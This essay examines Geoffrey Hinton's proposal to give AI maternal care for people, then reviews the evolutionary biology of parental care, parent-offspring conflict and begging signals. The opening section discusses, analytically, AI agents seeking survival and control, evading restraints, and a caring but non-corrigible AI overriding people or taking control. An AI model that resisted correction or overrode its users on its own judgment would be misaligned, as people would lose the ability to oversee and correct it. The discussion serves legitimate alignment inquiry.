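# What the evolution of parental care implies for building AI that cares for people

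## What does it mean to want AI to care for people as a parent does?

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on artificial neural networks, has proposed that developers give AI more capable than people something like a mother's concern for her child, so that people can live alongside it. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said on 12 August 2025 in a keynote at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes him as saying that "a mother being controlled by her baby" is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Hinton said that AI would replace people if it did not parent them.

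Hinton has kept returning to this proposal. At a public event in Toronto in November 2025, someone asked him whether work on it had begun, and he answered, "Not really." He said there might be other ways to coexist with a superintelligent AI that has its own intentions, but the only one he could see was to make the AI "care about us more than it cares about itself" (Balogh, 2026, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*). A column on TechCentral.ie mentions a Canadian radio interview in February 2026, and TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) links another call for a "maternal instinct" to a summit in New York around the end of May. In September, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reported Hinton's view that a more intelligent AI might be safer if "its main concern is our well-being".

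Hinton made two more statements in October 2026. On the 20th, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, he compared people and a more capable AI to a dependent child and its parent, and asked whether a protective disposition could last in a system able to rewrite its own code. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* relays this from the Spanish news agency EFE. On the 23rd he gave the Vienna Gödel Lecture, an annual public lecture at the Technical University of Vienna, under the title "Is AI Like us and will it like us?". The advance notice, TU Wien Informatics' *#LiveStream* (2026), advertised a "reframing" of the problem of coexistence, which Balogh describes as the relation of mother to child. According to News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* (2026), Hinton wanted AI to be trained to care more about people's welfare than about its other goals,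 and wanted as much effort to go into making it kind as into making it clever.

Hinton's emphasis changed over those fourteen months. In Las Vegas he talked about who controls whom. His later remarks are mainly about what the AI cares about most, which is an importantly different question.

The column on TechCentral.ie calls the "maternal" metaphor sexist because it treats care as feminine. The argument doesn't depend on the parent being a mother. In many bird species both parents feed the chicks, and in many fish species the father guards the eggs alone. This report uses "caregiver" for whoever gives care and "recipient" for whoever gets it, whether a young animal or a person an AI serves.

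### The argument in four premises

Hinton has made the case in talks and interviews, never as a formal argument, but its steps are easy enough to lay out.

1. Capable agents will seek survival and control. An agent, in this sense, is an AI that takes actions over many steps towards a goal. Hinton expects smart ones to "very quickly develop two subgoals", staying alive and getting more control. The goal itself hardly matters: an agent that someone has switched off finishes nothing, and one with more power over its surroundings can finish more.
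2. Dominance over such agents will fail. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports him arguing that people cannot keep machines permanently subservient. Systems much smarter than their owners will find ways around whatever restraints the owners devise.
3. Care is separable from capability. Developers could make a system more caring without making it less able, and greater ability does not bring care along with it.
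4. A caring system will not want to remove its care, even if it can. Of his AI mothers Hinton said that "most of them won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct", since they would not want us to die.

The claims about survival and dominance rule out AI as a servant that people keep in check. Separability then allows for another kind of AI, and the claim about not wanting to remove care is meant to show that the arrangement would last.

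There is a reason for that last claim beyond sentiment. Suppose someone offers a mother a pill that would end her concern for her child. She decides with the concern she has now and can foresee what would happen to the child, so she refuses. Agents tend to protect their goals in this way, because giving up a goal makes it less likely to be achieved. Hinton fears this tendency in an AI whose goals are indifferent to people, but he relies on it to preserve an AI's concern for their welfare. He said only "most", though, and at Starmus he treated whether care would last as an open question.

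None of the premises includes a method for producing the care. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, and the philosopher Paul Thagard have both discussed how or whether engineers could produce it.

### Responding, caring and yielding

A toddler cries because she is hungry, and her mother puts down her work and feeds her. Ten minutes later the toddler runs towards a road. Her mother catches her and carries her back, though the toddler screams.

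When we say, as is natural, that the toddler in the kitchen controlled her mother, "controlled" could refer to at least three relations, and the scene doesn't let us tell them apart. The mother responded to a signal, since the cry changed what she did. She valued the child's welfare and fed her for that reason. She also yielded to the child, who wanted her to stop working when she wanted to continue.

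A parent can respond to a child and value the child's welfare without yielding to the child's wishes. When a toddler runs toward a road, the mother responds to the child more closely than before, because where the child runs determines where she runs. She runs because she values the child's welfare, and she gives the toddler's wish to keep going no weight against the danger of traffic.

Each relation can also occur alone. A machine that dispenses food whenever a microphone picks up crying would respond to the toddler without valuing anything about her. A servant who had no interest in the child but was under orders to do whatever she asked would yield to her and open the gate to the road.

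Care, in the strict sense, is the motive of pursuing another's welfare for its own sake, which is different from obeying their requests. The mother at the road has this motive. A wider term, "caregiver deference", means a stronger caregiver's readiness to let a weaker dependent's signals and needs direct what it does. The mother shows plenty of this too, because the child's need completely directs what she does. A caregiver can defer in this sense and still overrule the child.

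It seems fairest to read Hinton's proposal as a call for care, with responsiveness as a means to it and yielding left unsettled. His phrase "controlled by her baby" sounds like yielding, but his other remarks point the opposite way. TechCentral.ie quotes him as saying that "an assistant is someone you can fire" while "you can't fire your mother", and a being that nobody can fire has the final say. In the September interview that Ma describes, he said that a very benevolent superintelligent AI would push people out of the way only when its task made this essential. But he also said that an AI so much smarter than us would often just "take control away from us" because that is how to get things done. Such an AI would be acting like the mother at the road.

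Many AI safety researchers treat getting AI to yield to people as a separate goal from getting it to care for them. They call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown even when it thinks the person is wrong. A caring AI need not be corrigible, and the objection that maternal care can turn into domination is based on this possibility. Biologists have gathered evidence on whether young animals control their parents in any sense beyond prompting them.

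### Why a trait evolved and what moves the animal

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common when the individuals that have them leave more surviving offspring. Suppose some birds guard their eggs a little longer than others, and their young tend to inherit the habit. If the benefit of saving more eggs outweighs the food and safety the parent gives up, long guarders will become more common in the next generation, and more common still in the one after that. Over many generations, this process can produce elaborate parental care without foresight, through small differences in which individuals leave descendants.

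So there are two good explanations for why the mother fed her toddler. One is that she descends from a long line of parents who fed their crying children, and those children lived to have children of their own. The other is that the crying upset her and she wanted her daughter to be well. Biologists call the first explanation ultimate and the second proximate. Both can be true because they answer different questions.

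A parent's motives differ from the evolutionary explanation for them. A mother may love her child without ever having thought about her genes, and adoptive parents love children who carry no recent copies of theirs, so parental love is not a hidden attempt to spread genes. Selection also has no goal of getting children looked after. It favoured whatever motives happened to leave more descendants in the conditions of the time, even when those motives led to neglect.

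The difference between the two explanations is the reason to hope that the comparison could work at all. Selection gave animals a motive to care for their young, and something else might produce that motive in an AI. If parental care were instead a calculation about genes, it could not carry over to an AI, which has no genes, ancestors or offspring.

### How training shapes an AI

That something else would have to be training. A neural network is a long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers start with numbers that produce nonsense and improve them in small steps. In the first stage, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and each step adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation slightly more probable. In later stages, the model produces answers or carries out tasks, and a rule called the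 reward function scores the results. The scores may come from people, from another model that imitates people's judgements, or from an automatic check such as whether a program runs.

One step of this kind of learning looks like this:

new θ = θ + η · ∇J(θ)

Here θ stands for all the numbers in the network and J(θ) for the average score the network gets with them. ∇J(θ) is the direction of change that raises the score fastest, and η is a small step size. After many thousands of these steps, the network produces the behaviour that scores well.

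The resemblance to selection is plain. In both cases a blind process keeps what does well by some measure, and the measure need not appear anywhere in the motives of the thing it shapes. A mother does not pursue the number of her descendants. A network that training has rewarded for helpful answers may likewise come to pursue helpfulness, or the approval of whoever gives the ratings, or something else that went along with high scores during training. (To say that an AI pursues or wants something is to say that its choices reliably steer towards it. Whether any feeling goes with the steering is a separate question, though Hinton does not rule out that AI systems have subjective experience.)

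Hinton objects to the order in which developers now train AI models. He said in Vienna that they first train models on everything, which lets the models take on all sorts of personalities, including a psychopath's, and then use human feedback to suppress the bad tendencies. He compared this to covering a rusty car with a nice coat of paint, News.at reports. He would have an AI learn good behaviour first, from curated data, and encounter bad behaviour only once it can recognise it as bad.

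This is part of what researchers call alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people intend, or what is good for them, and not merely what they ask for or reward. In Ma's account, Hinton illustrates the problem with an AI given the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent concludes that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one works out that people wanted less carbon dioxide so as to have a better world to live in. But a system could understand that intention perfectly and still pursue the literal target, and the proposal for a caring AI is meant to address this remaining gap. The definition of alignment also includes two goals that can conflict, since what people intend may differ from what is good for them, as in the road example.

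### What an engineer would need from the comparison

"Mothers love their babies" describes a result without explaining what produces it. An engineer who wanted to build something similar would need to know what the animal detects, how it responds internally, and what preserved that response over generations, in enough detail to ask whether a machine could have a counterpart. If parental care turned out to depend only on particular hormones acting on a mammalian brain, the comparison would give the engineer a goal but no design for reaching it.

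Training would also need some way for what happens to the recipient to affect the network's weights. In animals this happened automatically: when parents neglected their young and the young died, the tendency to neglect became less common. Balogh simulates a world in which a few people become thirsty, and a learner can either bring them water or carry on with a task of its own that earns reward. He proves that if J(θ) counts only the learner's own reward, and nothing about the people's outcomes reaches the learner in any other way, then one can relabel every outcome, calling poisoning a kindness and relief a harm, without changing any training step or the final weights. Mathematically this is close to a truism, and it leaves open what a language model learns from human writing about help and harm. But it does give engineers a reason to examine where the recipient's welfare enters the training.

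Any counterpart the engineer finds must also work despite the differences between the two cases, some of which are large. A mother cannot directly edit her own brain. Her child grows up and the gap in ability closes, whereas Hinton expects the gap between people and AI to widen. She has a few children, whom she has mostly known since birth, while a widely used AI deals with millions of adults who disagree with one another and have not asked it to act as their parent.

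Engineers must also choose which parts of parental care to copy. A parent will carry a screaming child away from a road, so someone who hears "controlled by her baby" and expects an AI that stops when told to stop may get one that overrides its users when it judges them to be in danger. Even if the comparison broke down on several of these points, it could still be useful as a list of faults to test for. Real parents neglect their young, feed impostors and overrule their children for their own convenience, and a machine could plausibly do each of these.

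## Why does selection produce parents who sacrifice for their young, and where does it stop?

A hooded seal nurses her pup for four days. She eats nothing in that time and gives it about 8 kg of milk a day, while the pup grows from 22 kg to 45 kg, according to Balshine's *Patterns of parental care in vertebrates* (2012). An account of parental care has to explain why she gives so much and why she stops after four days.

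### Counting copies of a gene

In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964), the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping relatives will spread. Suppose a gene makes an animal help a relative. The help costs the helper C, counted in surviving offspring that it will now not have, and it gains the relative B, counted the same way. The gene loses copies through the helper. It gains copies through the relative, but only if the relative carries the gene too. Call the chance of that, through shared ancestry, r. On average the gene gains rB and loses C, so it spreads when

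rB > C

Biologists call this Hamilton's rule and r relatedness. Relatedness is 1/2 between parent and child and between full siblings, 1/4 between half-siblings and 1/8 between cousins. In the companion paper, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964), Hamilton explained that the helper must give its relative more than 1/r units of reproductive success for every unit it loses, which means more than two for a full sibling and more than eight for a cousin. An individual's inclusive fitness is its genetic success through its own offspring and through its effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness.

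Now apply the rule to a parent bird with food for one chick. Whatever this chick eats is unavailable to its nestmates, and the work of fetching it may leave the parent too worn out to breed next year. So the cost falls on other offspring, and the parent is related to each of them by 1/2, exactly as it is to the chick in front of it. The gain counts for B/2 and the loss for C/2. The halves cancel, and feeding the chick pays when

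B > C

Selection favours parents that treat the survival of all their offspring as equally valuable and give food where it most improves survival. In Hamilton's words, an animal "will seem to value" its neighbours' reproductive success according to how closely they are related to it.

Biologists have argued for years over this way of counting. Nowak's *Evolution of eusociality* (2010) has a section headed "Rise and fall of inclusive fitness theory". The dispute is mostly about insects such as ants, whose workers raise their mother's young and have none of their own. The explanation of parental care doesn't depend on the outcome because, as Hamilton pointed out, sacrifices for one's own offspring make sense in any theory that measures success by the number of offspring who reach adulthood.

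### When care beats having more young

In *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection* (1972), Robert Trivers introduced the standard term "parental investment" for anything a parent puts into one offspring that raises its chance of surviving but reduces the parent's ability to invest in others. The size of the investment is the size of that reduction, which may have little to do with the energy the parent uses. A bird that drives a predator from its nest uses hardly any energy but may well die doing it, so Trivers counts this as a large investment.

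An animal can have more young instead of caring for the ones it has. Suppose a frog can lay 100 eggs and leave, with two surviving, or lay 20 and guard them. Guarding produces more surviving young only if more than one in ten of the guarded eggs survive. Jamieson and Kohl (2026), in *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, state that for selection to favour care, investment in current offspring must raise lifetime success more than other uses of the same time and energy. Those other uses include staying alive, growing (larger females often lay more eggs) and finding another mate.

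Parental care makes the most difference to helpless young. Guinea pig pups run about and feed themselves soon after birth, whereas puppies and kittens die if nobody warms and feeds them. Helplessness is probably an effect of care as well as a cause, since young born undeveloped can survive only where parents reliably look after them.

Family size also affects how much a parent sacrifices. Balshine reports that species with long, intensive care tend to lay a few large eggs, while species with little or no care tend to lay smaller ones. If a parent has two young, each is half of its output for the season, and a large, well-provisioned youngster also provides more food for a predator.

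Harsh surroundings can change how much care selection favours and how long it lasts. Some tropical frogs breed in tiny pools that few predators reach, but the water level, temperature, oxygen and food in these pools all fluctuate. A parent there can carry its tadpoles to a better pool when conditions get worse. The most demanding care known in frogs, in which the mother feeds her tadpoles unfertilised eggs, evolved together with the use of extremely small pools. Harshness also seems to explain why hooded seals nurse for only four days. They breed on ice floes that often break up, and a mother who spread the same milk over a month could lose the pup before she finished.

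Selection also favours a male's care less when he is less likely to be the father. If he has a 60% chance of paternity, his average relatedness to the brood is 0.3 instead of 0.5, and the benefit of his care has to be correspondingly larger. In fish, males give more care in species that build nests or spawn in separate pairs than in species that spawn in groups, where several males may fertilise the same eggs. *The evolution of exceptional diversity in parental care and fertilization modes* (Vági, Katona and colleagues, 2024) describes this pattern and adds a reason for male care that is unrelated to paternity. A male who already defends a territory can guard eggs in it with little extra effort, and can guard several females' eggs at once.

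Mothers can also end up with the wrong young, and parents learn to tell their own from others where that mistake is likely. Hamilton drew on the ornithologist Niko Tinbergen's experiments with herring gulls, which nest on the ground in crowded colonies. Gulls accept a strange chick in the first two or three days after their own hatch, but drive strangers away by the end of the first week, which is about when chicks start to wander. Among tropical terns, sooty terns nest on the ground and learn to recognise their own young within four days, while noddies nest in trees, where chicks can't stray, and never learn to.

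### How rare care is, and who gives it

Under most conditions selection has not favoured parental care. The vast majority of ray-finned fishes, the group that includes nearly all familiar fish, give none. Among other vertebrates, care occurs in 6–15% of frogs and toads, about 20% of salamander species and about 3% of lizard and snake genera, but in all 24 species of crocodilian, according to figures collected in *Parental Care as an Affective Process*. In *The evolution of parental care in insects*, Gilbert and Manica (2015) compared more than 2,000 insect species and concluded that ancestral insects probably gave no care and that, where care evolved, it was mainly by females.

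Nearly all birds and mammals care for their young, and they also have the largest brains for their size of any vertebrates. This doesn't settle whether intelligence brings care with it or the two are separable, as Hinton believes, because milk, warm blood and helpless young confound the comparison. The pattern also has exceptions. Some pythons coil around their eggs and shiver to keep them warm, and about 1% of bird species leave all care of their young to other birds.

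Species differ as much in who cares for the young as in whether anyone does. Among birds, both parents care in roughly 80% of species, the mother alone in 8% and the father alone in 1%; in another 9%, more than two related birds look after the young in one nest, according to *Prospects for sociogenomics in avian cooperative breeding and parental care*. Among mammals, the mother always cares because only she makes milk. Jamieson and Kohl find that fathers help in only 3–5% of mammal species; Balshine's figure of 9–10% is for genera. Animals other than the parents give some care in 30–50% of mammal species, but regular care in far fewer.

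Trivers proposed that many fathers provide no care because a male who stays with one brood gives up chances to father others, while a female has usually invested much more in each egg and loses more if it fails. Whether she keeps caring for a brood should depend on how much she would have to invest to replace it. Trivers's argument that her large past investment commits her to further investment therefore needs qualifying, because she can't recover that investment whatever she does next.

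### Where parent and young disagree

The condition for the parent bird was B > C, but the chick is related to itself by 1 and to a full sibling by only 1/2, so a gene that acts in the chick to get it more food will spread as long as B > C/2. If its mother's later young will have a different father, they will be half-siblings, and the condition is B > C/4. Trivers worked this out in a 1974 paper. Biologists call it parent-offspring conflict, meaning the difference between how much investment is best for a parent's genes and how much is best for the offspring's.

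A worked example shows how big the difference can be. Let x be the amount of food a mother gives her current young. Suppose the benefit to that young is 10√x and the loss to its future siblings is x. The square root means that each mouthful helps a little less than the one before, as it does in life.

For the mother, the best x makes 10√x − x as large as possible. The benefit rises at a rate of 5/√x per unit of food and the cost at a rate of 1. She does best where the two rates are equal:

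5/√x = 1, so √x = 5 and x = 25

The young counts the cost to full siblings at half, so its best x maximises 10√x − x/2:

5/√x = 1/2, so √x = 10 and x = 100

With half-siblings the cost counts for a quarter:

5/√x = 1/4, so √x = 20 and x = 400

The mother's optimum stays at 25 in every case, because she is equally related to all her offspring, whoever their fathers are.

| Food given (x) | Benefit to the young | Cost to its siblings | Balance for the mother | Balance for the young, full siblings | Balance for the young, half-siblings |
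|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 37.5 | 43.75 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 75 |
| 400 | 200 | 400 | −200 | 0 | 100 |

When x is below 25, mother and young both gain from more food. With full siblings, both lose from more once x passes 100. Between 25 and 100, their interests conflict. At x = 49, for instance, one more unit of food gives the young about 0.71 and takes 1 from its siblings. The mother has a net loss of 0.29, but the siblings' loss counts only half for the young, so it has a net gain of 0.21.

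The numbers are invented, and the fourfold gaps come from the square root. The order of the optima depends much less on these choices. Whenever extra food brings diminishing returns and the young discounts its siblings' losses more than its mother does, the young's optimum is higher than hers. The two would coincide only if r were 1, as between clones.

Weaning is the familiar case. Young monkeys scream at and chase mothers who refuse them the nipple, and the mothers push them away, sometimes for weeks. The theory predicts this struggle because nursing one infant delays the next. But the struggle is only moderate evidence for the theory. The screaming shows that the infant would take more milk than its mother will give, but it might be screaming because it is hungrier than she realises, and observers can't tell from the screaming how much milk would be best for the mother and how much for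 the infant.

### Must the parent win?

The biologist Richard Alexander objected in 1974, the same year Trivers's paper appeared, that the parent would always win this conflict. *Does Mother Nature Punish Rotten Kids?* (Bergstrom and Bergstrom, 2000) sets out his two arguments and what became of them.

Alexander's genetic argument was that a child that takes more than suits its parents will have children that do the same to it, so it will leave fewer descendants in the end. Richard Dawkins replied that this cost is real but too small to decide the matter, and Alexander later agreed. In the worked example, a gene gets a first-born 100 units of food where others get 25. The first-born's benefit rises by 50, and the cost to its younger full siblings rises by 75. But only half of those siblings carry the gene, so the gene gains 50 through the first-born and loses 37.5 through them. It therefore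 spreads, even though the mother ends up 25 worse off, as Alexander said.

His other argument, that the parent is bigger and stronger, is harder to dismiss. But strength doesn't help much if the weaker party can make refusal harmful to the stronger one. Bergstrom and Bergstrom imagine a lamb with an inherited rule: if your mother stops nursing you before a certain age, bleat until a predator comes. A ewe who weans this lamb early loses it, so she leaves more descendants by giving in. A rational lamb would never carry out the threat, and a rational mother would know that. The threat works because the lamb follows the rule and can't reconsider.

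In the model, any weaning age between the mother's optimum and the lamb's could persist, provided that mutations changed the behaviour of only one party at a time. So relatedness sets the limits of the conflict but doesn't determine where it settles within them. The sheep are hypothetical, and the model shows only that the parent isn't guaranteed to win. Dawkins had a more everyday reason to doubt that parents must win. A chick knows how hungry it is, but its parent has to guess, which is why begging matters so much.

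### The contest in pregnancy

A fetus is in a better position than a lamb to get more food from its mother. Haig (1993), in *Genetic conflicts in human pregnancy*, argued that a fetus and its mother compete over how much food the fetus gets, and that much of the odd physiology of pregnancy can be understood as ways each shifts that amount in its own favor.

Early in pregnancy, cells from the fetus invade the lining of the womb and rebuild the mother's arteries there into wide vessels that she can't constrict to reduce the blood supply. The fetus then has direct access to her blood, and she can't lower the nutrients reaching the placenta without starving her own tissues. The placenta can also release hormones straight into her circulation. Haig proposed that one of them, human placental lactogen, makes her body respond less to insulin, the hormone that clears sugar from the blood, so that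 sugar stays available to the fetus for longer after each meal. The mother responds by producing more insulin, and if she can't produce enough, she develops gestational diabetes. Haig also proposed that preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, occurs when a poorly nourished fetus increases its own blood supply by raising the resistance in the rest of her circulation.

The New York Times (2006) reported that Haig compared this conflict to a tug of war in which both sides pull hard and the flag in the middle barely moves. If he is right, a calm pregnancy may result from two large, opposing efforts that balance, so it is not evidence that the two sides agree.

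The rebuilt arteries are an anatomical fact, and they are hard to explain if the mother alone controls what the fetus receives. The purpose of the hormones is Haig's interpretation. Someone who sees pregnancy as cooperative could argue that the fetus needs sugar, a healthy mother lets it have some, and diabetes is a malfunction rather than a result of conflict between them.

Imprinted genes, which behave differently according to the parent they came from, are harder for the cooperative account to explain. Haig's explanation is that the amount the fetus should take for a gene to spread best can depend on which parent the gene came from. If the mother's later young will have a different father, a gene from the fetus's father has no chance of being in them by descent. In the worked example, such a gene does better the more the fetus takes, without limit. A gene from the mother has a 1/2 chance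 of being in each of them, and its optimum is 100. (The 400 in the table is the optimum for a gene that acts the same whichever parent it came from.) Harvard Magazine's *Prenatal Competition?* (2006) reports that when scientists made mouse embryos with two fathers and no mother, the placenta grew large and healthy but the embryo stayed a disorganised cluster of cells. The father's genes seem to build the organ that takes from the mother, as Haig's theory would lead us to expect. The experiment doesn't rule out other reasons for this difference between the parents' genes, but I know of no equally simple one on the cooperative view.

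### What the child's welfare counted for

In AI researchers' terms, selection aligned parents with spreading their genes, and with their child's welfare only to the extent that it helped spread those genes.

Selection often took parental care a long way. In the worked example, the mother is equally related to all her children, so her optimum of 25 is also where someone who cared equally about each child's survival would stop. A mother who gives a chick less than it begs for may be protecting its siblings, so it would be unfair to call every limit on parental care a failure to care.

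But the agreement depends on what the sum includes. It includes only surviving offspring, so suffering that doesn't affect survival or reproduction is left out. Suppose a sickly chick gains a fifth as much from food as a healthy one, so that the benefit is 2√x. The mother's optimum is then where 1/√x = 1, so x = 1. The sickly chick gets a twenty-fifth as much food as the healthy one, however badly off it is. Selection favors care where it brings a return, which can be far from where the need is greatest, and the same arithmetic helps explain much abandonment and infanticide.

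This makes selection a poor process to copy wholesale when building AI that cares for people, even if something could stand in for kinship. The motive to care that selection produced in mothers is more promising, and it extends beyond kin in other animals as well as in human adoptive parents. Hamilton counted emperor penguins among the awkward cases for his theory because, by one report, those that lose a chick show a "positive passion for fostering" other birds' young.

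## Does the young animal control its parent?

Hinton's comparison assumes that the weaker party can direct the stronger. A hungry nestling stretches up, opens its mouth and calls, and its parent puts food in. Biologists call these sounds, postures and displays begging signals. They prompt the parent, but whether they control it depends on what determines how much food a given amount of begging brings, and on whether the parent can stop responding. Most of the evidence comes from birds, because researchers can film their nests and swap their eggs.

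A parent bird that arrives with a caterpillar has a few seconds to choose among four or five open mouths. It can see how big each chick is, but not how much good the caterpillar would do each one. Begging might reveal this, but parent-offspring conflict gives each chick a reason to exaggerate. A chick that begged as if starving when only slightly hungry could get more than its share. If every chick did this, begging would carry no information and parents would lose nothing by ignoring it, but parents do respond to it.

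### How a cost can keep begging honest

Suppose an extra item of food adds 6 units to a hungry chick's reproductive success and 2 to that of a chick that has just eaten, and that begging reduces either chick's success by 3, through the energy it uses or the risk of attracting a predator. The hungry chick gains 6 − 3 = 3 by begging. The fed chick would get 2 − 3 = −1, so it does better to keep quiet. A parent that feeds whichever chick begs will therefore feed the hungry one. Any reduction between 2 and 6 would have the same effect.

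If begging has no drawback for a chick, both chicks beg and the parent can't tell which one is hungry. This can hurt the hungry chick too. If the parent's other young lose 5 when it gives the food away, feeding a hungry chick is worthwhile but feeding a fed one isn't. When half of all chicks are hungry, food given to a random beggar is worth only 4 on average, so the parent does best to ignore begging and the hungry chick goes without.

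The zoologist H. C. J. Godfray published a general model of this kind in 1991. In the model, a chick's need varies by degrees, the parent can't see that need, begging does the chick some harm, and the parent feeds according to how hard the chick begs. Godfray found an equilibrium, a state in which no chick would do better by begging differently and no parent by feeding differently. In this equilibrium, each level of need produces its own level of begging, so the parent can accurately judge the chick's need from its begging.

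The weaning example from the previous section gives a simple version. There, x units of food brought the young a benefit of 10√x and cost its siblings x, and the mother's best amount was 25. Now let need vary by writing the benefit as 2n√x, where n is the chick's need and n = 5 gives the original example. A mother who could see n would give n² units. She can't, so suppose she follows a rule: a chick whose begging costs it b gets 2b units of food. With full siblings, the chick does best with the b that maximises

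2n√(2b) − b − b

The first term is the benefit of the food, the next is the siblings' loss of 2b, which counts half for the chick, and the last is the chick's own loss from begging. The total is highest at b = n²/2, where the chick gets n² units of food, exactly what its mother would have given if she could see its need.

If a chick with a need of 3 begs as if its need were 5, it gets 25 units of food. The food is worth 30 to it, but it loses 12.5 through its siblings and 12.5 through begging, which leaves 5. If it begs according to its real need, it gets 9 units, which are worth 18, and loses 4.5 in each of the same two ways, which leaves 9. Exaggerating leaves the chick worse off because any chick loses the same amount from the extra begging, while the extra food is worth less to a chick that needs it less.

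The chick with a need of 5 loses 12.5 by begging honestly, which cuts the mother's balance from 25 to 12.5. Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann asked in 1997 whether such signalling does more harm than good.

But begging may not have to harm chicks so much in practice. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026), in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, find little evidence that begging does birds much harm, although some studies report that it does, such as *Benefits of Extra Begging Fail to Compensate for Immunological Costs*, on southern shrikes. They point out that recent theory puts less weight on the harm honest chicks suffer and more on what a chick would lose by begging differently. In the first example, the fed chick never begs, so it never suffers the harm that keeps it quiet. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test,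 since finding that begging does little harm no longer counts much against it.

### Do chicks hold back for their siblings?

Relatedness to its siblings can restrain a chick's begging, so begging itself doesn't have to harm the chick as much. In the first example, the fed chick gains 2 from the food and its siblings lose 5. If they are full siblings, that loss counts as 2.5 for the chick, so it keeps quiet even if begging does it no harm. If they are half-siblings, the loss counts as only 1.25, so the chick will beg unless it loses more than 0.75 by begging. In the second example, a chick that begs enough to get 25 units loses 12.5 by begging if its siblings are full siblings and 18.75 if they are half-siblings.

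But free begging stays honest only under narrow conditions. If the food were worth 3 to the fed chick instead of 2, the chick would beg even at its full siblings' expense. Brilot and Johnstone (2003), in *The limits to cost free signalling of need between relatives*, showed that free signals are likely to remain stable only when need varies very widely. They thought this most likely early in the chicks' growth, when parents can more easily meet the whole brood's demands.

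The theory that chicks hold back for their siblings is stronger than the evidence that real chicks do so. In *Begging intensity of nestling birds varies with sibling relatedness*, Briskie, Naugler and Leech found evidence that chicks beg more intensely when nestmates are less closely related. But researchers have rarely shown this within a single species, according to the review *The costs of extra‐pair behaviours in birds*.

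In 2016, Shana Caro, Stuart West and Ashleigh Griffin compared about 60 bird species. They found that chicks' begging matched their need less closely where they had nestmates, where their parents were likely to breed again, and where their parents were likely to separate or die, which would make any later chicks half-siblings. The University of Oxford's summary lists long-lived seabirds that keep one mate, such as albatrosses, among the species with the most honest begging, and blackbirds and great tits among those with the least.

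Bebbington and Kingma (2017), in *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals*, accepted that competition between nestmates makes begging less honest but disputed the result about separation. They argued that both parents breed again after a separation, so the chick loses nothing by getting two sets of half-siblings instead of one set of full siblings. When they left out separation and looked only at the chance that both parents would survive, they found no relation between that chance and honest begging across 63 species.

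Levin, Caro and colleagues (2019) replied in *Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness* that this counts young that would have existed anyway. Suppose a chick asks for less, and each parent can then give later young an extra benefit B. The total of 2B counts as B for the chick if the parents stay together and the later young are full siblings, but only as B/2 if the parents separate and the later young are half-siblings. In Levin and colleagues' model, a chick does best by taking two-thirds of its parents' resources when no parents separate, and eight-ninths when all do.

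Levin and colleagues have the better argument about separation. But a parent's death should also make begging less honest, and their arithmetic doesn't explain why Bebbington and Kingma found no such effect. The evidence that competition encourages exaggerated begging is stronger than the evidence that kinship restrains it.

### Contests and displays of strength

Some biologists see begging as a scramble in which chicks jostle, stretch and call, and the parent feeds whichever mouth is most prominent. Hungry chicks try harder, so food still tends to go where it is needed. Royle, Parker and Hartley (2002), in *Begging for control*, pointed out that the evidence for honest signalling also fits models in which the young control who gets the food. The distinction matters for Hinton's comparison because the parent in Godfray's model learns what each chick needs and gives the amount that suits the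 parent, while in a scramble the chicks' competition determines which of them gets fed.

In Godfray's model, vigorous begging is a sign of need, but it could also be a sign of health. A parent that can't raise its whole brood will leave more descendants if it feeds the chicks most likely to survive, so its chicks gain by looking strong.

None of these accounts fits every species. Tree swallow mothers favour their smaller chicks, which beg more. In blue-footed boobies, the largest chick begs most and gets the most food. Caro, Griffin and colleagues (2016) report in *Unpredictable environments lead to the evolution of parental neglect in birds* that a hoopoe mother sometimes forces food into the beak of a large, silent chick while smaller ones beg beside it. In that case, the begging chicks don't seem to control their mother.

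### What a parent can learn from begging

Redondo and Parejo-Pulido measured how much begging reveals about hunger. They took two young chicks from each of 25 spotless starling nests in central Spain, fed them on a fixed schedule and tested them 30, 60 and 90 minutes after their last meal. They played a recording of a parent's feeding call to set off the begging, and an observer who didn't know the aim of the study scored each chick's posture from 0 (no begging) to 4 (a fully upright stretch).

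Hungrier chicks begged harder. They stretched fully in 19% of displays after waiting 30 minutes, 36% after 60 and 48% after 90. But a parent has to infer hunger from posture, which is much less reliable. On these figures, a fully stretched chick had a 47% chance of having waited 90 minutes, compared with 33% for a chick picked at random.

Begging gave parents even less information in the wild. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido filmed 24 nests and scored 934 feedings. A chick's posture and its place in the order of begging together provided about 3–4% of the information needed to know exactly how long it had gone without food. Intermediate postures were especially uninformative. A chick usually rose quickly to its highest posture for that display and then sank back, so a half-raised chick might be finishing its display.

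Starling parents may need only coarse information about their chicks' hunger. They brought a single item on about 94% of visits and handed it over within about four seconds, so they only had to pick out a hungry chick. They favoured the first to beg and, among those that begged later, the ones that stretched higher. They also favoured heavier chicks and those in good positions in the nest, which fits a scramble among the chicks better than a rule based on need alone. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido conclude that several levels of hunger share the same signal, or that part of the display works mainly by catching the parent's attention. Their results come from one species, with chicks about six days old, but they are strong evidence against a close match between hunger and begging in these starlings.

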